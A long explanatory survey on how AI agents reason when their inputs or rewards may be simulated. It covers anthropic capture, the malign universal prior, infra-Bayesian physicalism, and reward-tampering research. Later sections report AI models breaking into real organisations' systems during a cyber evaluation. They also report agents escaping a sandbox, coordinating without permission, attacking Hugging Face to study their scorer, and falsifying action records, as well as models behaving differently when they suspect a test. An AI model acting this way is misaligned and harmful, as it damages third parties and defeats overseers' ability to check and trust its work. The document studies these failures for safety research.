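Weatherson (2003), in *Are You a Sim?*, objects that a person should base her beliefs on her particular information, not on the proportion of people who have some property. Limiting the principle to properties she doesn't know whether she has doesn't solve the problem. For example, a woman may not know whether she has an illness that affects 1% of people, but if she has its main symptom, she shouldn't put the probability at 1%. Bostrom can reply that his principle covers only people with no relevant information, so the dispute is about whether anyone is in that position. On the view that Elga associates with Williamson, a woman in a real garden has evidence that a simulated woman lacks, so the principle doesn't apply to the real woman.

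Birch, in *On the simulation argument and selective skepticism*, questions where the simulation argument's figures come from. The argument assumes that people have good evidence about how much computing physics allows, but poor evidence about whether they are flesh and blood. If our world is a simulation, the world running it may have different physics, so Bostrom's estimate of N may not apply there. This makes any precise value of f_sim hard to defend, though Elga's pill-bottle example shows that it doesn't make the hypothesis self-refuting.

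The case for assigning a high probability to these hypotheses can be simpler for an artificial agent. Developers often test a program in simulation before they install it in a robot, and they can run thousands of these tests. They don't have to simulate a human brain, and they only have to simulate the part of the garden that the camera shows.

### How a simulator could change a real choice

An ancestor simulation may have no purpose that depends on what its inhabitants decide. In strategic simulation, by contrast, the simulator wants something from a real agent and uses simulated copies to get it. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* traces the idea to Rolf Nelson, who proposed it on an online message board in 2007. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) calls it "anthropic capture". It works as follows:

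1. The simulator chooses a real agent whose decision affects something the simulator wants.
2. It runs many copies of the agent and gives them the same observations as the original.
3. It keeps these observations accurate until the decision, so the agent's history gives it no reason to favour the hypothesis that it is the original.
4. After the decision, it rewards the copies that made the choice it wanted and punishes the others.
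5. The original agent, which has reasoned that it is probably a copy, makes that choice too.

The original never receives the promised reward, because the simulator controls only the copies. If the original would have made the same choice without the copies, the simulator gains nothing by running them.

Suppose a simulator wants the robot to pour today's water down the drain. There are 99 copies of the robot, and each gives itself a 1% chance of being the original. In the real garden, watering brings an average reward of 0.9 and draining brings 0.5. In the simulated gardens, the keypad sends a reward of 1 after draining and 0 after watering. The table compares a robot that values observed reward with one that values only the health of plants in the outer world.

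| What the robot values | Value of watering | Value of draining | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed reward | 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0 = 0.009 | 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 1 = 0.995 | Drain |
| Plants in the outer world | 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009 | 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 | Water |

The first robot will drain the water whenever it thinks the probability of being a copy is above 2/7 (about 29%), so a single copy would have been enough. If the simulator could send a reward of 1,000 instead of 1, a probability of 0.04% would be enough. Limiting the size of rewards makes the agent harder to influence, but doesn't make it immune.

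The second robot gives the simulated gardens no value, so they don't affect its decision. The simulator could still influence it by promising to water plants in the outer world for every copy that drained its water. If the robot had good reason to believe the promise, it could accept the trade without being deceived.

### When the agent has to find out whom to serve

A robot that cares about the outer world is less safe if it has to infer from its inputs what to care about. *Probable environment hacking*, an Arbital article, considers an AI that identifies its programmers as the cause of the keystrokes it receives and tries to do what they want. Suppose the owner has likewise built her robot to serve whoever is pressing the keys on its keypad. If the robot decides that it is probably in a simulation, it will also decide that the simulator is probably pressing the keys. It will then drain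 the water because it takes the simulator to be its owner and thinks the simulator wants this.

According to the article, an AI is open to this attack if three conditions hold. First, it reasons about what causes its inputs. Second, it expects distant superintelligences to want something in its part of the world, and to choose their actions partly because the AI can predict them. Third, its goals depend on its beliefs about its environment in a way that others can exploit.

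The harm comes from the AI's own beliefs about the distant superintelligence, so it can occur even if the superintelligence is somewhere no signal can leave. The superintelligence would do best if the AI expected the simulations and nobody had to run them. The article recommends that AI systems with limited tasks not think about distant superintelligences. It also recommends a check that depends directly on an input the programmers control, rather than on the AI's theory of where that input comes from.

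An AI that only answers questions can cause the same trouble. Matolcsi (2024), in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument*, imagines an oracle, an AI that honestly predicts what people will observe after each possible decision. Humanity is in a dispute with an alien civilisation and asks the oracle whether, in ten years, the President will approve of having gone to war or of having given up territory. By any ordinary calculation, humanity would win the war and the President would approve of having fought it.

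The oracle reasons that it is probably in a simulation, because simulating an oracle at a decisive moment takes little compute, since the simulation needs no planets or people. It also judges that the aliens' values are more common among civilisations than human ones. It concludes that the simulators are more likely to favour the aliens, and to show an approving President only if it recommends giving up the territory. It therefore predicts that the President will approve of surrender, and people follow its advice.

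Matolcsi identifies two mistakes in this arrangement. First, the oracle and the people who rely on it shouldn't assign the same probability to being simulated. A farmer on one of the surrendered planets can rule out a simulation that contains only the oracle, since he wouldn't exist in it, but the oracle can't be sure that the farmer exists. Second, people asked for a probability when they cared about expected value. The decision determines who controls whole planets in the outer world but affects almost nothing in a short simulation, so the outer world should get far more weight than it would based on probability alone.

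He applies the second point to himself. He thinks that when he is writing about simulations, he is probably in one that will soon end, perhaps with a message of thanks in the sky. But he wouldn't bet $100 on seeing the message, because the winnings would be nearly worthless to him.

### Simulators within a universal prior

The oracle had to think of the simulators for itself, but in an agent like AIXI, they might gain influence through the prior alone. Paul Christiano argued this in a 2016 blog post, "What does the universal prior actually look like?", and *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) sets out the argument at length. AIXI uses the universal prior, also called the Solomonoff prior, in which each extra bit of length halves a program's weight.

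A program that predicts the robot's camera images by simulating our universe has to encode the laws of physics, the camera's location, and a way to turn the camera's physical state into a picture. The last two could take many bits, because one camera is a tiny and unremarkable part of a universe.

A rival program might simulate a different, simpler universe in which intelligent life evolves. The universe's inhabitants discover that a short program could describe their universe, and realise that anyone who uses the universal prior will give weight to that program's output. They choose a place in their universe that a program could easily read, and write predictions there of what the robot's camera will record. The predictions are accurate until the robot faces a decision the inhabitants care about, then become misleading.

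One objection is that a program that predicts well and later misleads must be longer than one that always predicts well. Xu replies that the program contains only the laws of the other universe, its starting state and a rule for reading the output. The inhabitants of that universe devise the plan to mislead, so it adds nothing to the program's length.

Xu estimates that such a program could be very short. His example uses Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a simple rule. He allows about 6 bytes for the rule, 8 for a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life and 2 for reading the output, and gives a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes in total. He thinks describing the circumstances of an important decision that relies on the universal prior would take at least a million bytes, far more than he allows for a universe whose inhabitants might want to influence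 that decision. All of these figures are guesses, and the least certain is the 8 bytes for the starting pattern.

The inhabitants can also concentrate their efforts. The universal prior has a version for each programming language, and the inhabitants can ignore every version that gives their universe little weight. Xu guesses that this leaves between one universe in a million and one in a billion. If only one decision in a thousand is important, they can ignore the rest as well. Together, these choices multiply their weight in the cases they care about by between 10⁹ and 10¹², which has the same effect as shortening their program by 30 to 40 bits.

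The other universe doesn't have to be simpler than ours. *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* (2025) quotes an example from Wei Dai, in which a civilisation in a universe with our laws of physics simulates a trillion copies of our planet. Specifying one of these copies takes about as many bits as specifying the real planet, so each copy has about the same weight as the real planet. An agent on the planet should then think it is about a trillion times more likely to be on one of the copies than on the real planet.

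Every important decision that passes without interference should be evidence that such simulators don't exist. The 2025 post argues that an agent would eventually learn this, but only slowly, and might fear interference for many years. Wei Dai answers that the simulators could end each simulation soon after interfering and start a new one from a later point in the real planet's history, so their total weight would not fall.

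### Doubts about the argument

The universal prior ignores how long a program runs, but simulators have to consider it. If they use computing power to predict a distant robot's camera, they can't use it for things they value directly. Xu replies that much of this computation is a fixed overhead that they can spread over many universes. He also considers a "speed prior", which penalises slow programs. This would probably reduce the simulators' weight, because their program has to simulate the evolution of life before it predicts anything useful.

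*am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* (2024) develops this into a more serious objection. Simulators who live inside programs could influence the universal prior, but they can't work out how anyone would use it, because no program can compute it. They can study only universes in which people use a practical approximation. People who want answers in a reasonable time would choose an approximation that favours fast programs. The simulators could predict such an approximation but would have no influence over it, because a program that simulates a whole universe is slow.

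A commenter replied with the example of one of ten experts who advise a government. She can work out how to make the government trust her without simulating the government or the other nine experts. This shows that a rough understanding can be enough to influence a decision, but not that slow simulators would have much weight in a prior that favours speed.

Competing simulators might also cancel each other out. Suppose there are 100 copies of the robot as well as the original, with 50 rewarded for draining the water and 50 for watering. The only remaining difference is the 0.4 gained by watering in the real garden, so even a robot that values observed reward will water the plant. But if the split is 51 to 49 in favour of draining, and the robot knows this, it will drain the water. When copies greatly outnumber originals, the two sides must be almost exactly balanced to cancel out. A robot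 that had no idea which side was larger would expect the simulated rewards to cancel out on average, and would water.

Xu doubts that the simulators' influences would balance out. The prior favours short programs so strongly that the simplest universe whose simulators care about a given decision may outweigh all the others. Simulators with different aims could also take turns. If simulators in 100 universes each tried to influence a decision with a probability of 1%, those in each universe would get about a hundredth of the possible gain.

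An agent might also defend itself by refusing to respond to the simulators. One commenter on the 2025 post argued that an agent that decided to ignore simulators would probably not be in their simulation, because they have no reason to copy an agent that would ignore them. Another commenter answered that an agent can refuse only if it recognises what is happening. To the agent, a hypothesis controlled by the simulators is just a belief about the world. If the robot's model predicts that draining the water will keep the plant healthy, the robot sees no threat to resist.

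Matolcsi's *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* concludes that the argument isn't obviously flawed, but that the universal prior probably isn't malign in practice. For the argument to work, the simulators' universe has to be simple, produce life fairly early and provide a lot of computing power, and its inhabitants have to care about influencing other universes. Matolcsi thinks this probably won't matter in the intermediate term, since relying on an oracle is dangerous for more ordinary reasons.

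A commenter on Xu's post thought that human motives, at least, are hard to capture in this way, because concrete, immediate concerns usually outweigh abstract speculation. Kosoy replied that people have done very strange things because they believed that gods would send them to heaven or hell. Neither cited a trained system that had changed its behaviour because of such reasoning. The argument is therefore a reason to design very capable agents carefully, but it does not explain any known behaviour of present systems.

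### Utility defined on computations

In a review of *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Kosoy argues that the problem isn't specific to the Solomonoff prior. She describes a highly intelligent being summoned by seven wizards to save their world. The being soon understands the laws of this world, and the hypothesis that she is in a simulation wouldn't explain them any better. But she is puzzled about why she sees the world through her own eyes and not those of a wizard or a milkmaid. Simulators who wanted to influence her would build their simulation around her point of view, so the simulation hypothesis explains this well. The being concludes that simulators are her true summoners, and sets out to satisfy them.

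Kosoy attributes this problem to the being's hypotheses, which are about its own observations. Each hypothesis must explain both the world and the being's place in it, and simulators can make that place easy to describe. She expects the same problem in any sufficiently powerful agent that prefers simple explanations and has hypotheses of this kind. Her earlier proposal, which defined rewards by possible experiments, doesn't avoid the problem, because a simulator who controls an agent's future observations also controls the results of its experiments.

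Her alternative is infra-Bayesian physicalism. An infra-Bayesian agent can use a set of probability distributions as a single hypothesis and, like the agent on Wyeth and Hutter's ignorance reading, judges each plan by whichever distribution is worst for it. In AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), a podcast interview, Daniel Filan gives the example of a sequence in which every second bit is unpredictable to the agent. An ordinary Bayesian agent might treat these bits as tosses of a fair coin, and would be wrong if two-thirds of them were zeros. A set of distributions can include that possibility along with many others, which helps an agent in a world too complex for it to model exactly.

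Each of a physicalist agent's hypotheses describes a universe from the outside, including how its physical state depends on the results of computations. The universe counts as running a computation if its state would have been different had the result been different. For example, a pocket calculator runs 7 × 8 because it would display something else if the answer weren't 56. The agent is itself a computation, so it can consider which universes run it. The agent's utility depends on which computations the universe runs and on their results.

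This removes two of the simulator's advantages. A hypothesis no longer needs extra bits to specify which camera the agent is looking through, so a simulator gains nothing by making the agent's viewpoint easy to describe. A reward signal also has no value in itself, so a simulated keypad that sends a 1 gives the robot no reason to drain its water.

A simulator can still influence an agent whose utility depends on which computations are run. If the agent values certain computations, such as those that make up a happy life, a simulator can offer to run more of them, and the agent would count this as a real gain. The agent also can't prefer an original to a perfect copy. If a simulated plant involves all the same computations as the one on the owner's windowsill, the agent values both equally, which an owner who wants her own plant watered might not accept.

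Kosoy also requires utility to be monotonic, which means that running an additional computation can never make the universe worse. Kosoy requires this because the framework's method for identifying computations can show that the universe runs a particular one, but can't rule out that it runs others too. An agent that plans for the worst case would have to assume that any computation it disliked was running no matter what the agent did, so its dislike could never affect its choices.

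Suppose an agent gives a value of 10 to a universe that runs one happy life and 1 to a universe that runs one miserable life. If it has to choose between them, it can prefer the happy life. But it must give a universe with both lives a value of at least 10, so it can't count the misery as a reason to prevent the second life, even though most people would want to prevent it. The same condition protects the agent from one kind of blackmail, because if a simulator threatened to create a million miserable lives, the agent couldn't count them as a loss.

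## How trained systems behave when inputs or rewards may be unreal

Ring and Orseau's reinforcement-learning agent uses the delusion box because they define it to maximise reward. Developers of present-day systems usually instead adjust a neural network by trial and error, using reward to decide which way to adjust it. The finished network may aim at reward, at something else or at nothing in particular. The formal results can't show which, because they take the agent's goal as given.

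### Whether training on reward makes reward the goal

Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that trained systems will probably not have reward as their main goal. He is discussing policy-gradient methods, in which a system acts and receives a reward, and training then makes the actions that led to high rewards more likely in similar situations. Reward changes the network, but the network need not represent or value reward.

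His example is an AI that a person trains to put rubbish in a bin by pressing a button whenever it succeeds. The AI's calculations at those moments are about rubbish, so each press strengthens those calculations. If the AI later works out what the button does, it could press the button itself, but its training has never strengthened a tendency to seek button presses. An AI that cares about clearing rubbish also has a reason not to press the button, because it can predict that doing so would make it care about the button instead and leave the rubbish where it was. The observation-utility agent declines to rewrite its evaluator for the same reason.

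Turner argues that even if training keeps whatever earns the most reward, it need not favour systems that seek reward, because it selects equally strongly for everything that goes along with reward. If an agent is rewarded only at a goal square, and that square is the only red one, training selects just as strongly for reaching red squares as for seeking reward. He points out that the theorems guaranteeing that certain learning methods find the policy with the highest reward depend on thorough exploration, and a real agent that tried every possible action would soon destroy itself. He accepts that AIXI would wirehead, and that trained agents might value their own reward strongly, since some people do.

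Demski agrees that reinforcement learning doesn't by definition produce reward-seekers. But he argues, as in his example of the bridge and the training records, that feedback can't correct a system for aiming at the reward signal. If the owner of the plant-watering robot trains it with her keypad, no key press can count against aiming at the signal, because an accurate model of whatever sends the reward always predicts the reward at least as well as a rival model does.

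Turner answered that if the robot comes to care about plants before it learns how its training works, it may never think about the keypad at a moment when reward could strengthen those thoughts. Demski doubted that the order matters so much. He believed, with low confidence, that a piece of training data pushes a deep network in about the same direction whether it comes early or late, and he thought this might be truer of language models than of other trained agents.

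Turner has since acknowledged that language models weaken his answer in another way. These models learn what reward is from text before reinforcement learning begins, so it can strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary training won't produce it.

He has also described what would prove him wrong. Given a choice between getting more reward without completing the task and completing the task without more reward, a system would have to choose the reward over 70% of the time across varied tasks. It would also have to try to influence the reward signal itself, without anyone having instructed or specially trained it to maximise reward. This standard is demanding, but it requires the right kind of evidence. Reward tampering during training shows what training strengthened, but only a choice between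 the reward and the task can show which the system prefers.

### Models that grade themselves

Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, tested what happens when a language model supplies its own reward. Their prediction comes from a short proof. Suppose that tampering always gives the maximum reward of 1 and honest work gives at most r, which is less than 1. Later rewards count for less by a factor γ per step, so tampering forever is worth 1/(1 − γ). An agent that works honestly for one step gets at most r now, and at most γ/(1 − γ) afterwards. The difference is

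1/(1 − γ) − [r + γ/(1 − γ)] = 1 − r

If honest work earns at most 0.9, each honest step therefore loses at least 0.1, however patient the agent is.

They trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, for 500 rounds on each of three tasks: judging whether film reviews were positive, single-digit arithmetic, and summarising news articles in one sentence. In the first condition, the model only answered, and its reward was an external score of the answer. In the second, it also graded its own answer, but the grade did not affect its reward. In the third, the grade was the reward. The last two conditions used the same prompts, so any difference between them comes from using the grade as the reward.

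When Llama's own grades were its reward on the summarising task, the reward rose to about 0.95 while the external score, ROUGE, stayed at about 0.05. With external rewards, the ROUGE score was about 0.20. The gap between grade and score was 0.92 when the grade was the reward and 0.55 when it had no effect, so using the grade as the reward accounts for about 0.37 of the larger gap. Africa and Ting call the remaining 0.55 overconfidence. Some of it may come from the scale, because ROUGE measures how much of a summary's wording overlaps with a reference summary, and a good summary in different words can score well below 1.

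Models inflated their grades less where the right answer was clear. For film reviews, the inflation was about 0.20 when the grade was the reward and close to zero or negative when it wasn't. Mistral kept its arithmetic accuracy at 0.75 while inflating its grades, so a model can learn both the task and the tampering.

These results confirm that training will strengthen tampering if tampering is easy and rewarded. They are much weaker evidence about what the models want or believe. When the grade is the reward, the quality of the answer has no effect on training, and a model that writes a high number more often gets more reward. After 500 rounds it habitually writes high numbers, which it could do without believing that the summaries are good or preferring reward over good summaries. The training method is also one that Turner discusses, and the outcome fits his account, since reward strengthened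 the output that came before it.

### A reward that isn't worth tampering with

The proof assumes that tampering always beats honest work. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, studied a case in which abandoning the task for tampering is a mistake even by the agent's own reward. The agent moves around a small grid, where it has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. It gets close to 1 for a quick solution. It also has three "needs", which are to see new views, pick things up and open doors. Each need starts at 0.5 and grows with time. The agent's drive D is the sum of their squares, so it starts at 3 × 0.25 = 0.75, and at each step the agent receives a reward equal to the fall in D. Over a whole episode these rewards add up to

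(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (D_{T−1} − D_T) = D₀ − D_T ≤ 0.75

The agent can get at most 0.75 in this way. Some agents also had a button that set all three needs to zero. An agent that presses it at the start collects the whole 0.75 and can still reach the goal. On each of 200 sampled layouts, the best solution Metoyer found that used the button was worth at least 1.46.

The trained agents did far worse. 71 of 80 training runs learned to solve the grid without the button, but 2 of 80 did with it, and their policies earned only about 0.7 in total. In a second environment, with a ball behind a locked door, all 20 runs succeeded without the button and none of the 20 did with it.

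The agents' choices were close to random, which doesn't fit addiction to the button. Where needs grew slowly, they pressed it on only 6% to 10% of steps, compared with 14% for an agent choosing at random among its seven actions. Metoyer therefore describes the result as a failure to learn the task.

A likely reason is that the button removes a signal that guides learning. In the slow-growth setting, an agent that opens the door ten steps into an episode relieves a need of 0.5 + 10/160, which lowers D by about 0.32. If it had pressed the button ten steps earlier, the need would have grown back to only 10/160, and opening the door would lower D by about 0.004, so the agent would get almost nothing for making progress. Other runs support this explanation. Agents learned about as fast when their needs never grew back, which suggests that the signal had helped mainly by rewarding them once for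 each stage of the task. This explanation doesn't show why agents with the button also did worse than agents with no needs at all, 11 of 20 of which learned the task.

A small penalty for each press solved the problem:

| Penalty per press | Runs that learned the task | Steps spent pressing (median) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0% |
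| No button | 20 of 20 | – |

Metoyer recorded predictions before each round of experiments and reports that 9 of 23 hypotheses failed, which makes the main result more credible. However, the comparison with the best solutions came afterwards, and both environments are small grids. The main lesson for the theory is that a designer can't predict a trained agent's behaviour just by working out what its reward favours. The optimal agent would have pressed the button once or twice and then solved the grid, while the trained agents mostly wandered.

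### Tampering by language models

Researchers built simple tests of reward tampering long before language models could act as agents. The best known are the 2017 AI safety gridworlds, small games in which the visible reward can differ from what the designer wants. Metoyer describes a more recent study by Çağatan and Zhao, who gave language models text versions of these games. During reinforcement learning, the models settled on strategies with locally high rewards before they could find safer ones. Encouraging the models to vary their actions didn't help, because a little encouragement had no effect and a lot made training unstable.

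In 2024, Denison and colleagues trained language models on a series of tasks that became steadily easier to cheat at. Some of the models then rewrote their own reward function, which nobody had trained them to do. According to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), this happened in fewer than 1% of trials. Neither retraining the models not to cheat nor training them to be harmless eliminated the behavior. The review describes the training conditions as artificial and identifies the main uncertainty as whether models would do this under natural ones.

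Newer experiments often make tampering easy on purpose. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes a set-up in which a model in training can write to the environment that evaluates its answers, and so can get a high score for a wrong solution. The paper doesn't present this as typical of real coding systems, where developers could withhold permission to change the tests. A set-up like this is useful for studying how tampering develops inside a network, but not for estimating how often models would tamper if they had to find the opportunity themselves.

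### Taking real systems for a test

A language model can also be wrong about whether its surroundings are real. Developers test models in invented situations, and the models' training data includes descriptions of such tests. Africa and Ting cite *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) as evidence that the most advanced models are getting better at recognising tests.

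Test results are harder to interpret when a model behaves differently because it suspects a test. Suppose that a model misbehaves in 1% of cases when it suspects a test and in 10% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 80% of test runs and 10% of real uses, it will misbehave in 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8% of test runs and 9.1% of real uses. If a model is instead more careless when it thinks nothing is real, tests will overstate how often it misbehaves in real use. With the two rates swapped, it would misbehave in 8.2% of test runs and only 1.9% of real uses.

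Researchers can't tell how often a model suspects a test by counting how often it mentions one. The model may act on a suspicion without writing it down, or write that something looks like a test because it has seen similar sentences in its training data. To show that suspicion affects behaviour, researchers have to vary how strongly the model suspects a test while keeping the task the same.

The opposite error, taking something real for part of a test, has already caused harm. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six test runs in which its Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. The exercise was to find a secret piece of information on another computer. The models' instructions said that the environment was a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding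 with an outside company that helped run the tests. Anthropic says that Claude treated the real systems as part of the exercise. The false instruction led the models to doubt accurate observations.

The three models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

- **Claude Opus 4.7** attacked a company that had the same name as the invented target. In all four runs its written reasoning eventually recognised that the company's system was real, but it didn't stop. In two of the runs it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.
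- **Claude Mythos 5** published a harmful software package, which 15 real computers ran. Early on, it wrote that this would be unacceptable on the real internet. It then decided that it was in a simulation, because it didn't recognise the certificates that secured its connections and because the computers gave the year as 2026.
- **An unreleased research model** assumed for most of its run that its targets were simulated. When it found that the computer it had broken into belonged to an account unconnected with the exercise, it concluded that the target was real and stopped.

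A date later than its training data and some unfamiliar certificates were weak evidence that Mythos 5 was in a simulation. Models are used some time after their training data end, so it should have expected both on the real internet too. The model also never reconsidered its conclusion. Even if its instructions had justified odds of 999 to 1 in favour of a simulation, ten independent signs, each twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation, would have raised the odds of reality by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, making the two possibilities about equally likely. Anthropic remarks that a human participant would probably have realised, from the effort needed to publish the package, that this was no longer just a test.

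Even a model with good reason to believe its target was simulated should have hesitated to attack. If outcomes matter only when an agent's inputs are real, the agent should choose as though they are real. Here, success in the simulation also had some value, because the developers wanted to measure the model's skill. Suppose that value is 1 and the harm of breaking into a real company is 1,000. If the model is 99% sure its target is simulated, the expected value of the attack is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −9.01. The attack is worthwhile only if the chance that the target is real is below about 0.1%.

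Opus 4.7 had already recognised in its reasoning that the target was real, so its behaviour needs a further explanation. Anthropic says that the models that carried on did so because they assumed the real systems were part of the challenge, but it describes this reasoning in only two of the four individual runs. In those two, the model mistakenly believed it had permission. In the other two, it may have continued out of a habit of persisting with tasks it had started, rather than because of any belief about the target.

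Anthropic found no evidence that any of the models was pursuing a goal of its own, and notes that the newest one behaved best. It warns against drawing firm conclusions from three uncontrolled cases. The models had different targets and saw different evidence, so the research model may have stopped because it found clearer evidence.

### Agents that studied their scorer

Another incident in July 2026 looks similar but seems to have a different cause. During a test of hacking skill, agents running on OpenAI's models escaped from their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that about 1,200 agents had contacted each other without permission and that about 700 of them joined the attack. According to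 METR, the agents realised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they expected it to help the group find ways to cheat and because they tended to help other agents. This explanation doesn't depend on the agents having mistaken Hugging Face for a simulation.

The agents had a false belief about their reward. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and they had found another way to produce the required answers. They could have submitted these answers and received full marks. But they believed that OpenAI's scorer would also check the record of their actions and reject an answer obtained by cheating, which it didn't do. METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They also looked for ways to falsify the record, and about 7% of the transcripts METR examined contained falsified entries, all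 small in scale. In the cases METR saw, the agents reasoned about deceiving the automated scorer, not people.

The agents tampered with the input to a reward function, and they found the opportunity themselves. Their behavior is the strongest sign so far that a trained system can make long, elaborate plans aimed at its score. It is less clear that they valued reward for its own sake, because some agents took part in experiments that were likely to ruin their own results so that others could learn from them. An agent that cared only about its own reward would have no reason to do this unless it had nothing to lose. Some of the volunteers did have nothing to lose, because they had little working time left or thought the scorer would reject them anyway.

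The agents' written reasoning doesn't resolve the question either. Turner points out that a model that writes about getting a higher reward may be using "reward" to mean doing well, or repeating what it has read about AI systems. It may also want the reward as a means to something else. METR's evidence is also limited because the transcripts were so long that the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

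OpenAI traces the behaviour to training. In one training task, an agent that was supposed to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original found a way to copy it and was rewarded. In other tasks, agents received rewards after exploring parts of their environment that they weren't supposed to use. Both kinds of behaviour became more common during training runs that contributed to the incident. The impossible tasks then gave the agents a reason to use what they had learned. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other.

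This history fits Turner's account of what reward does, because training strengthened the methods that had earned reward. But the history doesn't show that the agents had only a collection of habits. Methods that work on many tasks could also come from a single aim, such as satisfying whatever does the scoring, and reward would strengthen that aim each time it succeeded.

After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model attacked the surrounding computer systems during the same test. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software of the public version of ChatGPT. This drop could have happened because the attacks were a habit tied to the conditions of training, or because the model aimed at reward and expected a scorer in the test but not in the public product.
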